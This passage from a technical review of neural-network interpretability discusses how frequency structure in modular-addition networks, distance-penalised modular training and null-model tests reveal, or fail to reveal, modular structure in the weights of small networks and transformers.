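Sorting random weights by their strongest frequency would also produce a pattern, but a very different one. The 512 units would spread over all 56 frequencies, about nine to each. The strongest frequency would explain only (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/56)/56, or about 8 per cent, of a random unit's variation.

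A measure that does not depend on order confirms the concentration. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) applies the inverse participation ratio, the reciprocal of the participation ratio described earlier, to the frequency components of each unit's weights in a similar network. The average was about 1/2, the value for two equally strong components, such as the sine and cosine of one frequency. Random weights would give about 0.03 for a modulus near 100.

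The outgoing weights provide a held-out check on the order of the hidden units. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the two matrices that follow these units to get one matrix from the units to the 113 answers. A unit whose activity follows one frequency also has outgoing weights at that frequency, so ordering the units by activity produces blocks in this matrix, even though the sorting did not use it.

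Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a null model to this kind of test. For networks with a modulus of 31, it compares keeping or removing the strongest frequencies with keeping or removing randomly drawn ones. Two similar known algorithms for this task are nicknamed the clock and the pizza. The paper finds that the formula for the clock explains 81 per cent of the variance in an artificial example of the pizza, so a good fit does not show which one a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that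 different training settings can lead to different mechanisms.

The blocks are therefore good evidence about which units share a frequency, but weaker evidence about how those units combine. The order of the blocks has no meaning, so the block for frequency 14 could just as well come after the block for 35. This case is convincing because the sorting rule comes from the arithmetic of the task and gives each unit a label that researchers can check against other evidence.

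### Training that builds the layout

Training can also give storage positions a meaning. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, call their method brain-inspired modular training, because long connections are costly in a brain. They place the units of each layer evenly along a line, stack the lines, and add a penalty to the prediction error:

λ Σ d|w|.

Here w is a weight, d is the distance between the two units it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term penalizes the biases. In one set-up, d is 0.1 for units directly opposite each other and 2.1 for units at opposite ends of their layers, so the penalty on the same weight is 21 times as large for the more distant pair.

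Gradient descent can shrink a long connection but can easily get stuck with a useful unit in the wrong place. Every 200 steps, the program therefore picks the units with the largest total weights and, for each one, makes the swap within its layer that most reduces the penalty. The swaps don't change the network's function.

The proof that training leaves hidden units exchangeable does not apply here, because the distance penalty gives a unit different updates in different positions.

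A heatmap of such a network in stored order should show its large weights near the diagonal. The band alone isn't evidence about the task, because the penalty discourages weights far from the diagonal. A gap in the band is more informative. In one test, where the researchers knew the correct structure in advance, the network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula.

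Liu and colleagues also trained a network on addition modulo 59. Its connections formed a tree with three separate modules. Removing one module reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the module, so each is essential. The researchers compare this to majority voting, although a majority vote would usually survive losing one voter.

The layout is specific to one training run. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁶ to the starting weights noticeably changed the connections to the output layer, though most modules stayed in place. Other random starting weights produced different arrangements, usually with an odd number of modules and a similar tree shape. The general shape is therefore better evidence about the task than any unit's position.

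The method reduces accuracy only slightly on small problems, for example from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on MNIST. *Growing Brains* (2023) applies the method to recurrent networks with hidden units on a 20 by 20 grid, but Liu and colleagues leave open whether it works for large models.

### Modularity in transformer weights

Recent studies of transformers and related models use several null models. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models that first learned simple artificial tasks. The researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and then trained the models on new tasks. On two of these tasks, shuffling greatly reduced the benefit of the earlier training. This result shows that the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their sizes, but the experiment does not test for groups of units.

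*No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) tests directly whether units linked to rare words form clusters. It compares their modularity, the measure used earlier for random graphs, with that of 100 random sets of the same size, and concludes that the rare-word units do not cluster.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports strong modularity in an architecture related to the transformer. The test used a matrix of connections between 8,192 units and kept only the entries above a threshold. Modularity stayed nearly constant even with more than a million entries kept, or about 128 per unit. At that density, the modularity of random graphs and of products of random low-rank matrices had fallen to almost zero. The low-rank products are a useful baseline because the real matrix is also a product of smaller matrices. But the real matrix has a few very large values, so a shuffle that kept its values and the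 strengths of its units would be a stricter test.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) is the closest successor to the work of Filan and colleagues. Zhang studied DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, by turning each of its 12 feed-forward blocks into a graph, dividing the graph into 12 groups, and comparing its n-cut with those of 20 entry shuffles. Before pruning, the n-cut was on average 0.27 lower than in the shuffles, whose n-cuts varied by only about 0.002. The gap was 0.45 in each of the first three blocks and as small as 0.10 in a later one.

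Pruning 70 per cent of the weights doubled the average gap to 0.54, and pruning 90 per cent raised it to 1.03. Part of this increase comes from which weights pruning removes, because the gaps were only 0.33 and 0.48 when Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled the surviving weights. Neither type of shuffle preserves the units' norms, so unequal strength among the units may again contribute.

Zhang then tested whether the more modular networks also make simpler decisions. For each of 100 image classes, a program searched for a class circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about that class when every other node is fixed at its average value. The circuits were slightly larger in the pruned models (15.6 to 15.9 per cent of the nodes) than in the original (15.0 per cent), even though the pruned models' weights were up to four times as modular by the n-cut measure.

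The circuits capture something the model needs. After pruning a model without retraining it, Zhang restored the removed weights inside each class's own circuit, which undid 93 per cent of the total damage. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or random sets of nodes undid at most 42 per cent.

Training a network to be sparse from the start may work better than pruning it. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero. On simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models that predicted text equally well. This shows that sparse training affects circuits, but a dense model is not a null model for blocks in the weights. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a network's computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights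 from a computation that dense training has already organised. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.
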